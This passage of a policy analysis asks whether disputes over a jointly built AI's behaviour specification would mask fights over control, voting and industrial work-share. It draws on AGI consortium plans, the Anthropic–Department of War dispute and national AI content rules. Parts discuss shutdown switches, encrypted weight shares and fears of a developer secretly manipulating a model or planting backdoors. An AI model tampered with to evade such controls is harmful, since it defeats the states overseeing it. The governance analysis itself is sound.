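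Partners also choose one another, which can make a settlement look more effective than it is. Imagine 100 proposed programmes. In 50 of them the armed forces want similar weapons, and 10 per cent of these programmes break up over requirements. In the other 50 the needs differ, and 60 per cent break up. Suppose that agreeing on a leader has no effect on either rate, but that the partners manage to agree in 40 of the easy cases and only 10 of the hard ones. The programmes with an agreed leader would then have

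40 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.6 = 10

break-ups among 50, or 20 per cent. Those without one would have

10 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.6 = 25

among 50, or 50 per cent. Anyone comparing the two groups would conclude that settling the leadership cuts failures by more than half, although in this example it does nothing. GCAP may owe some of its calm to this effect.

A programme whose leadership changed while its partners and requirements stayed the same would be more informative. The Eurodrone may come close. With Dassault gone, Germany, Italy and Spain have less reason to argue about Airbus's lead, but they still have the same heavy twin-engined aircraft. If they now agree to make it lighter or cheaper, the rivalry between Airbus and Dassault was probably part of what had prevented the change. If one of them joins France in complaining about the weight, it will be harder to blame that rivalry for the dispute.

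## Whether disputes over a joint AI's behaviour would hide fights over control

Some European governments now see advanced AI much as their predecessors saw fighter jets in the 1980s: too expensive to develop alone and too important to buy from abroad. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to set up a joint laboratory with private partners to reduce their reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. It will start with more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027. Seven countries launched the initiative in Paris on 2 December 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026).

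A joint AI project, in which several states develop one of the most capable AI systems together, remains hypothetical, but several groups have published plans for one. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), for example, puts the cost of a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI at €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The plans are detailed enough to ask whether the members would argue about how the AI should behave when the real issue was who controlled it.

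Developers build a large AI model in two stages. In pre-training, they use many specialised chips and a huge amount of text and other data to produce a general model. In post-training, they adjust it so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and answers in a certain way. The result is a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. The closest equivalent to a weapon's requirement in an AI project is the behaviour specification, a written statement of how the AI should act, what it should refuse and whose instructions it should follow.

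### What the members would have to settle

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralised plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most kinds of valuable work at least as well as people. Training an AI with more than a set amount of computing power would be illegal everywhere in the world except at one secure facility.

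Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that the United States run a project with eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. In an earlier report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought preferred this precedent to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and to CERN, the European physics laboratory, because it thought people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

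Two other plans leave out the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good AI researchers but too few resources to keep up alone. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a company that would link national laboratories and firms, as Airbus once linked aircraft makers.

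| Plan | Votes | Data centres | Weights | Staff | Access and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | No rule | One neutral site, perhaps in Singapore | Kept in the facility, off the internet | Vetted and monitored, with a ban on similar work after leaving | Benefits shared equitably among signatories |
| Intelsat for AGI | US 52%, two thirds needed for major decisions | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Encrypted, with a part for each founder | Those of the hired companies | Profit in proportion to investment, some for non-members |
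| CERN for AI | Partly weighted by investment | Central site plus spread-out computing hubs | Open, licensed or kept central, depending on risk | In-house teams for sensitive work, partner institutions for the rest | Sensitive work for full members only, income from licences |
| Bridge powers | No rule | A few core sites, fewer than the members | For the founders to decide | Leading researchers drawn back from abroad | Could depend on each member's contribution |
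| Airbus for AI | Open, to suit the partners | Local centres for running the AI | Each country owns its adapted version | National laboratories and firms | Each country runs its own service |

Only Forethought works out the votes in detail. It says the core idea is to let the Americans run the project from day to day while giving the others real influence over a few decisions. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including limits on the behaviour specification, the timing of deployment and any release of the weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

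The draft treaty attached to the plan mentions the two thirds of the votes but not the consent of the founders. The omission could matter a great deal. The plan sets aside 23 per cent of the shares for later members, including companies, whose shares would carry no votes. Another 10 per cent is for well-behaved countries, including those outside the project, which would probably have no votes either. If companies buy c per cent of the shares, all the other shares on offer go to voting members, and shares without votes drop out of the count, the American share of the votes is

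52 / (90 − c)

This exceeds two thirds when c is above 12. The United States could then set the limits on the AI's behaviour by itself. Forethought presumably intends to keep the American vote at 52 per cent, since it promises "meaningful constraints" on American power elsewhere in the plan. But a smaller founder worried about whom the AI would serve might gain more from arguing over how to count votes than from arguing over the wording of the specification.

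The draft treaty also treats choosing the company that builds the AI as a major decision, so the members would make that choice under the same rule as they use to set limits on the AI's behaviour. Germany, for example, could accept an American company in return for a clause on military use. As in weapons programmes, outsiders who saw only one half of such a trade could easily misread it.

### Design authority and work-share in an AI project

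The economic case for a joint AI project resembles the case for a joint fighter. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of training an AI does not depend on how many people in a country use it, so partners can share that cost as they would the fixed cost of an aircraft. Their list of a government's options is also close to Moravcsik's for weapons. A country can import a finished model, adopt one whose weights are public, back a national champion or join a partnership.

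The nearest equivalent of design authority is the right to train the model and approve later versions. Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that might do the work, and all three are American or American-owned. Like a fighter's designer, the company that trained the model would decide much of what the specification left open, and would do so more often, since AI companies replace their models far faster than air forces replace aircraft.

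Control over an AI is more divided than control over a fighter. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a chain from the model to computing power, application and deployment, and observes that no organisation holds all of it. A country can therefore have considerable power over an AI it did not design. Forethought's plan includes the Netherlands and Japan among the founding countries because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. The plan would also give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. The partners in a fighter project have no such switch. If one of them stops delivering wings, the aircraft already in service can keep flying for some time.

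The comparison works less well for work-share. People can identify which country built the left wing of a Eurofighter, but not which part of an AI model came from Italian data. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ordinary models, which absorb contributions irreversibly, with systems made of separate smaller models. In a modular system, a contributor could set conditions on the use of its part or withdraw it, and the others could rebuild the system without it. Most large models are not built this way, so members would have to divide inputs such as data centres and research jobs instead.

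The cost of a data centre is also a poor measure of the work that the host country's firms receive. Petropoulos and colleagues expected about €25 billion of their laboratory's first €30–35 billion to go on data centres, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that in practice computing power means American chips. If a country hosts a €5 billion data centre and €3 billion of that pays for imported chips, its own firms can receive at most €2 billion. Under Forethought's plan, the eight smaller founders would hold 15 per cent of the shares and host half of the computing power. That looks extremely generous by the standards of juste retour, though much of the money spent in their territory would go to the United States.

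None of the five plans adopts juste retour as a rule. Forethought would divide profits in proportion to investment, which returns money without reserving any work. Tan and colleagues reject permanent national quotas and want tasks to move to whichever member does them best, much like the "best athlete" rule. Petropoulos and colleagues come closer to juste retour by recommending that research and computing hubs be spread out so that several countries benefit.

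An AI project gives its members less reason to fight over shares of the product because they can all use the same model, whereas Spain could not use the aircraft Britain had ordered. Hausenloy and colleagues make a similar point about scientific discoveries, which the project could share with one more country at little or no cost. Members would still compete for chips to run the model and for the experience of building it. Abecassis and colleagues note that AI companies protect their methods mainly as trade secrets. A licence to use the finished model would not teach a country how to build the next one, so a government might defend its national laboratory for the same reason France defended Dassault.

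### How a behaviour rule could favour one member

A rule about safety or neutrality could decide which members' suppliers the project needed, just as a fighter's required range can decide who makes its engines. The planners' own proposals contain examples. Hausenloy and colleagues want to restrict today's usual way of training AI, because nobody understands the internal workings of the resulting models, and to favour designs that are safer from the start. They mention "cognitive emulation" as one candidate, which was being developed by Conjecture, the company where their co-author Miotti worked. This is no reason to doubt their sincerity, since people tend to work on what they believe in and so will often have something to gain from the safety methods they recommend.

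Abecassis and colleagues argue that bridge powers have "structural advantages" in building reliable AI, partly because of their strong data protection. If so, strict rules on reliability and personal data would help European firms in any project that also included American ones. Abecassis and colleagues also want the partnership to avoid foreign-owned computing power, since the owner could cut it off or tamper with the AI. That is a serious security concern, and acting on it would bring business to the members' own data-centre companies. But the paper openly presents this commercial benefit as another reason to join, so the commercial interest isn't disguised.

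Language offers a less obvious way to gain. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* suggests that contributors could divide a system's earnings by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The formula gives each contributor the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. In a hypothetical system that earns €90 million, country A supplies the chips, while countries B and C each supply data in their own language.

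| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI needs data from B or C | €60m | €15m | €15m |
| The AI must work equally well in both languages | €30m | €30m | €30m |

Under the first rule, B and C can replace each other, so neither is worth much. The second rule makes both indispensable and doubles their income at A's expense, although the total is the same. The second rule sounds neutral, and B's citizens may really want an AI that understands them, but an official in B's finance ministry would support the rule even if they did not.

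Safety is also an easier reason to give in public than profit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international body to oversee it. A government that blocked a partner's model as unsafe could appeal to that consensus. It would get much less sympathy if it said its own laboratory needed more time to catch up.

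The planners expect members to look after their own firms. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that governments with too much say over funding might favour projects that help domestic industry. They would fill the board with political representatives because a board that looked neutral could invite "backdoor influence". Tan and colleagues see a clear danger that corporate lobbying and national politics will make the AI less competitive. These warnings are about money and appointments. They support the view that members would very likely have industrial motives, but offer little evidence on whether members would hide those motives behind rules of behaviour.

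Members may also find it harder to disguise a fight over control when the dispute is about an AI rather than a weapon. France could tell its partners what its navy needed, and they were in no position to contradict it. But if one member claims that a shared AI gives dangerous help to terrorists, every other member with access can run the same test. Such a claim would work best as a pretext where the rules themselves decided who had access.

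### A clearance rule for evaluators

Suppose a member of a project like Forethought's proposes that only evaluators with a high security clearance may approve the release of a new model. The obvious justification is that evaluators may have to find out whether the AI can help someone make a biological weapon, and leaked results could themselves be dangerous. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends a MAGIC, includes clearances and strict limits on access among its security standards.

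The effect depends on whose clearances count. Forethought chose the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. If the project recognised only these five countries' clearances, evaluators from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could not take part until they passed vetting, which might take a year or more.

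Those four countries would keep their votes, and together they could still block a release, because it needs the consent of six founders and only five would be left. But they would vote on evidence that their own experts had not seen, and they could not get a model released if the cleared evaluators rejected it. A company in Germany that had adapted the model for hospitals might also have to show its methods to evaluators from countries where its competitors are based. The five countries' evaluators would gain all the experience of testing the most advanced AI. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* lists independent evaluation among the important roles still open to countries other than the United States and China. This rule could close that role to some of them.

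Part of the security argument can be put in numbers. If each of n evaluators has an independent chance p of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent for 20 evaluators and 26 per cent for 60. A government worried about leaks therefore has good reason to want few evaluators. The formula does not determine which countries they should come from. To justify excluding the four countries, the government would have to argue that their evaluators are more likely to leak, and the other governments could ask for evidence.

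The partners could also test the proposal by offering to accept the same number of evaluators and the same standard of vetting, provided that a joint office did the vetting and chose people from all nine countries. A member that cared only about leaks would lose little by agreeing, far less than one that wanted to control releases.

A refusal would not show whether the member's motive was security or control, because intelligence agencies are often reluctant to trust vetting they have not done themselves. The partners could then make a second offer to let the five countries' evaluators run the secret tests, as long as a panel from all nine decided on the release using a summary of the results. The secrets would stay within the five countries, which would lose only their sole right to approve. If the member also refused this offer, a desire for control would explain its position much better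 than security concerns would.

This example supports the argument that disputes over a joint AI's behaviour would hide fights over control, at least as a warning about rules that give one member's people or products a special position. The warning applies when the partners can think of another rule that would protect everyone about as well. The argument is still a prediction, because no joint AI project has yet had such a dispute.

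### Why the members might really disagree

People in different countries want different things from an AI, whoever builds it. One government may expect it to refuse to mock a religion, while another considers such mockery protected speech. Voters in different countries may disagree about whether an AI should help choose military targets. Governments and voters could hold these views even if their country had no AI company to protect.

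How much the members disagreed would depend on which countries they were. The nine founding members in Forethought's plan are all democracies, and several are close allies. The same plan encourages China to join later, and Hausenloy and colleagues hope that the United States and China might champion their project together. If a joint AI had to satisfy both governments about Taiwan, they would soon have a sincere argument over its behaviour. In a small group of similar countries, industrial motives would explain a larger share of the disputes, although there might be fewer disputes overall.

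Members could often avoid these disagreements by having different versions. Tan and colleagues propose that the partners share the pre-training and that each country then adapts the model to its own language and culture, and owns the result. They compare these national versions to airlines, which buy the same Airbus and operate it under their own flags. If the shared work costs P and each version adds Q, then n versions cost

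P + nQ

If P is €4.9 billion and Q is €0.1 billion, one version costs €5 billion and nine cost €5.8 billion, or 16 per cent more. Developing nine versions of a fighter would raise its cost by a larger percentage.

The saving may be smaller. Petropoulos and colleagues observe that progress in AI now depends heavily on post-training, in which the model learns by trial and error. If half of the €5 billion went on post-training and each country repeated all of it, nine versions would cost €25 billion. The members would hardly need to repeat it all, since they could share the training in mathematics or programming and vary only the final adjustments. They would still have to test every version for safety.

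If members can cheaply have their own versions of the AI, they are less likely to be forced into genuine disputes over speech or religion, the way air forces were over aircraft weight. A pretext also becomes easier to spot. A country that can have its own version for a few per cent of the total cost, but still insists that its rules on speech apply to every version, must want something more than an AI that reflects its own citizens' values. It may want to spread those values abroad or to control the common model.

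Some behaviour, however, has to be the same everywhere. If eight versions refuse to help with biological weapons and the ninth does not, terrorists will use the ninth, and all nine countries will be at risk. Military use raises a similar problem when one member fears another's forces, or that an ally will draw it into a war. A member that demands a common rule on these subjects may be completely sincere, and separate versions would not satisfy it.

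### When the AI's behaviour decides who holds power

The claim that an argument over behaviour is a pretext for one over control also requires telling the two apart. This may be impossible when the argument is over a clause about whose instructions the AI follows.

Forethought defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. If such an AI obeys a simple majority of the project's votes, the United States, with 52 per cent of them, could direct something like an enormous workforce, including scientists and military planners. If the specification instead tells the AI to refuse any order to override a member's government, the smaller members have some protection. The draft treaty offers an example of such a limit, meant to keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

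A country with no AI company or data centre might press hardest for that clause, because it has few other ways to protect itself. Its demand would be about both the AI's behaviour and power. France's nuclear fighter similarly combined a military requirement with control of the design, but that requirement was a reason for wanting control, whereas the clause would itself be the means of control.

This argument holds only if the AI is very powerful and does what the specification says. Hausenloy and colleagues stress that developers can't be certain what their models can do or how to align them with human values. If training is unreliable, a clause on loyalty may be worth less than it appears. A member that held the complete weights could also retrain the AI to ignore the clause.

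That is presumably why Forethought adds physical safeguards to the written ones. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. The plan includes this only if the technology allows it. It would not be simple, because chips have to work with decrypted weights at some point to run a model, and half of the chips would be in the United States. The shutdown switches are meant for use if the United States seizes the data centres after AGI exists.

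The members could bargain with these safeguards. A country that demanded a clause on loyalty might drop it in return for more control over the weights. In a weapons programme, such a trade would suggest that the requirement had been a pretext for seeking control, but with a very powerful AI it would show only that the country had found a safer way to get the same protection.

The argument applies to only part of a behaviour specification. Whether an AI may joke about religion, or how well it writes Dutch, has little effect on who governs whom, even if the AI is extremely capable. On those subjects behaviour and control remain separate, so a member could still use a dispute over behaviour to hide a fight over control.

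## What existing disputes over AI behaviour show

The best-documented dispute over what an AI may do is between the US government and one of its own suppliers. In early 2026 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, broke with Anthropic over two limits on how the military could use the company's Claude AI models. Both sides have published their cases, and the lawsuits have made emails and sworn statements public, so there is more evidence about motives than for most arms programmes.

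### What the department and Anthropic demanded

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts a mostly undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military came to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

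That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

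Amodei refused publicly two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he wrote that weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved may one day prove vital, but that today's AI is not reliable enough for them. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

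*Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) transcribes a podcast interview with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. Michael said he had inherited contracts with 25 pages of restrictions. He said that when he asked Anthropic what would happen if a Chinese hypersonic missile left the military two minutes to respond, the answer was "call me". He added that Anthropic denies this. In a court declaration, he also described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception.

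### Whether the limits or the right to set them mattered more

Anthropic's limits pass the test of timing because they were in its military terms from the start. Defending them was also expensive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A firm that had invented the limits for commercial reasons would probably have dropped them when Hegseth set his deadline, although Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for public relations, and a reputation for caution may well attract other customers.

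Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, so the department did not invent its demand specifically for Anthropic either. It is less clear what the two limits had stopped the military from doing. The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in the week of the deadline that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks government users requested. But the incident the government's lawyers repeatedly cited in California took place at a public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see nor prevent what the military asked Claude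 to do.

Michael's examples show that the limits could still have mattered later. He also described a swarm of drones attacking a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, with an AI picking out the decoys and aiming a laser at the rest. A military that expects such attacks has good reason to want to know in advance which automatic defences it may use.

The department's agreement with a rival, OpenAI, is more revealing. OpenAI announced it on the day of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But it also let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and it tied the limits largely to existing law and the department's own policies. The table compares the three arrangements.

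| Arrangement | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Who could relax them | Department's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract terms | Two fixed exceptions | Only both sides together | Rejected |
| Exceptions by telephone, as Michael describes them | The same, but Anthropic could waive them | Anthropic | Rejected |
| OpenAI's agreement | The same two subjects, tied largely to law and policy | Largely the government | Accepted |

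The department accepted limits on these subjects when the government could change the rules behind them. It rejected a more flexible version of Anthropic's limits when Anthropic would have decided on the exceptions. This resembles the test of offering a partner the specification it wants without the industrial lead, and it suggests that the department cared more about who set the limits than about what they were. The comparison is imperfect because the limits also differed in substance. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

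For Anthropic the two questions were harder to separate. It thought the law allowed kinds of surveillance that it would not support, so a limit that merely repeated the law would not have satisfied it. Similarly, a partner in a joint AI project might demand a say over the rules because it sincerely cared about the AI's behaviour and did not trust the other members' laws.

Hegseth and Michael both spoke openly about control. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's "true objective" was to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael compared Claude to an aircraft and said that Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the military where it can fly a plane. Amodei answered that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions. In Grossman and Hart's terms, he was asking for two specific rights, and Hegseth accused him of wanting the residual right to decide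 whatever the contract left open. In practice the two kinds of right overlap, because someone has to decide whether a laser that fires at drones by itself is a fully autonomous weapon, and neither side wanted to leave that decision to the other.

The gap in wording may have been small by the end. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The European fighter talks of 1985 also broke down when the two sides were within a few per cent of each other on the main figures. But a small difference in contract wording can matter more than a small difference in wing area, because one word may decide whether a use is allowed.

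### What the courts made of the motives

Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about why the department acted. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the department had praised Claude for two years under the same limits and kept negotiating after calling the company a threat. In her view, the department would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic.

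In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic under another law. The majority's reasoning, printed in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), was that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding and the department had given it contracts anyway. The department acted only when the company refused a term that officials considered essential, so the judges called the dispute contractual. The third judge thought the law did not authorise the designation and did not address whether it was retaliatory.

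Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

Lin thought the department was punishing a critic, while the majority in Washington wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Neither ruling suggests that the department objected mainly to the limits themselves.

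The government's lawyers also told Lin that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour in advance, whatever the department's contractual rights. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals judges found this fear reasonable, writing that the company "might manipulate Claude's design". Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model first.

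This is a dispute about design authority. If the department really feared a hidden change to the model, Anthropic could not have removed that fear by signing the "all lawful uses" clause. But the same fear would apply to any company that trains a model, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, so its distrust was of Anthropic itself.

Hegseth's two threats also make more sense as attempts to gain control, since either would have ended Anthropic's say over military use by removing the company or its limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated the company as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to security.

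There is less evidence that anyone acted for commercial gain. OpenAI won business, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to serve the US drug regulator. Yet Michael complained that the department depended on a single supplier and needed time to bring in others, an ordinary worry for a buyer. The dispute supports the idea that arguments about an AI's behaviour can really be about control. It offers little evidence about work-share, because nobody was dividing work.

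### Why a partner state is different from a supplier

The department's best argument would not work against another government. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supported the department in court, said that people accountable to the American public should define the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". If Germany wanted the same two limits on a jointly built AI, the United States could argue that the limits were wrong, but it could hardly deny Germany a say, because the German government is accountable to its own voters.

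Military alliances already work with limits of this kind. CDR Salamander, a blogger who served at the NATO-led headquarters in Kabul, compared Anthropic's terms to the "national caveats" that governments put on their troops in Afghanistan. In one district of the kind he describes, only 100 of 2,500 soldiers could join combat missions. The caveats infuriated him, but he planned around them. Governments evidently tolerate limits from an ally that they would not accept from a company.

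The balance of power would also be different in a joint AI project. A government can blacklist a supplier or threaten to compel it, and Hegseth said he had "many other vendors to choose from". Members of a joint project would have put their money into one model, and some might control chips or data centres that the others needed. They could not replace a partner as easily as the department replaced Anthropic, so they would have more reason to compromise and would lose more if they failed to.

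### Government rules on what AI may say

Governments also make rules about political content. In July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that developers must not build into the models' answers. One of its examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. Google had apologised for such pictures in 2024.

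Elon Musk's xAI, which had advertised its Grok model as an alternative to "woke" AI, was the most obvious company to benefit from the order, but the order did not shut out its rivals. Within about two months, the government's purchasing agency had agreed to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to federal agencies for a dollar or less each. Guidance in December 2025 let companies comply largely by submitting documents about their models. A rule meant to win business for one firm would probably have been harder for the others to satisfy.

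The order reflects a real difference of values, but among Americans. President Biden had ordered agencies to guard against AI that discriminates, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. A member of a joint project could therefore change its position on the AI's behaviour after an election, and its partners might suspect a pretext when only its government had changed.

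Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" when he banned its products in February 2026. That charge looks like a better example of a pretext, or at least of a convenient label. His administration had agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government a month after he signed the neutrality order, and the order lets an agency cancel a contract if a model breaks the rules. The department based the designation mainly on the contract talks, trust and the risk of tampering. Its memo, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, did warn of "hidden biases or backdoors", but it treated them as a security risk in a model controlled by a hostile company.

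China's rules are stricter and apply to any generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China. Since August 2023, providers have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine the state or the socialist system. To check compliance under a 2024 technical standard, companies need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those they try. They also need 500 questions that it should answer, such as harmless ones about Chinese history, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these.

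Chinese companies benefit because foreign ones find it hard to enter the Chinese market. Apple, for example, chose the Chinese firm Alibaba to help supply AI features for iPhones sold in China. China's AI rules are only part of the reason, since China blocked many foreign websites long before it introduced them, and OpenAI does not offer its services there.

The political requirement looks genuine on the test of timing, because the Communist Party censored newspapers and websites for decades before China had any AI companies to protect. A draft of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. After they complained, regulators required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted research and internal business uses, but kept the rule on socialist values. This suggests that officials probably cared about the political rule itself, regardless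 of who gained from it.

Both sets of rules have an important limitation as evidence, because a regulator or a buyer can set a rule and let companies decide whether to follow it. Partners in a joint programme have to agree on the rule, and a pretext would be useful in that bargaining.

### Differences between models from different countries

Models from different countries give different answers, at least on Chinese politics, which makes it harder to dismiss arguments over values as cover for something else. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, repeatedly put 145 questions on the subject to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of the time and Baidu's 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 per cent of the time.

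When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. They also withheld more information than the American models when the questions were in English, so a shortage of uncensored Chinese training text cannot fully explain the difference. The study measured censorship, which reflects the wishes of the Chinese government more than those of Chinese users, but the government's wishes are the relevant ones here because governments would negotiate a joint project. Several of the models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

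Maarten Buyl and colleagues used a less direct method in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, first posted in 2024 and later revised. They asked 19 models to describe nearly 4,000 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then had each model judge how favourable its own description was. Models from different geopolitical blocs favoured different people and values, as did models from different American companies. The people and values a single model favoured also varied with the language used.

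The differences within one country matter for the pretext claim because, if two American companies can build models with noticeably different politics, a government that asks for its own company to train the joint model may want certain values as well as business. The differences between languages suggest that developers could adapt a model to each country's preferences without building a new one from scratch.

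Neither study shows how far close allies would disagree. Germany and the Netherlands are unlikely to disagree over anything nearly as serious as whether a shared AI should discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Arguments about political content would probably be milder in a project among democracies, so a member that broke up the project over one would deserve more suspicion.

### Competing for Europe's AI data centres

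European governments already compete for shares of joint AI projects without mentioning the AI's behaviour. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June it had received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. Poland and the three Baltic states bid jointly. In Germany, companies discussed a single national bid but then submitted rival ones.

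The bidders talked about jobs, investment, cheap electricity and independence from American suppliers. They could state these aims openly because the Commission was offering the gigafactories partly to achieve them. Hosting one is also expensive. Under the Commission's plan of July 2025, the European Union would pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries would have to pay at least as much. If the equipment cost €3 billion, the EU would pay up to €510 million, those countries would have to at least match it, and private investors would pay most of the rest.

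Countries have also found a simple way to share a computer. Finland hosts LUMI, a supercomputer it bought with the EU and a group of other European countries. The EU controls half of the computing time, and the members of the group divide the other half according to what each paid. A country that provided a tenth of the group's money would get 5 per cent of the total computing time. This is juste retour applied to computing hours, and it is much easier than applying it to aircraft because one hour on the machine is worth about as much as another.

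These contests are some evidence against the pretext claim, since governments that can ask openly for a data centre have little reason to invent a dispute about something else. But the governments did not have to agree on how a model should behave, because users of LUMI or a gigafactory can train whatever models they like within the law. The joint laboratory that European countries launched in December 2026 may be a better test. If it builds its own model, the members will have to decide how that model behaves while still competing for the laboratory's sites and jobs.
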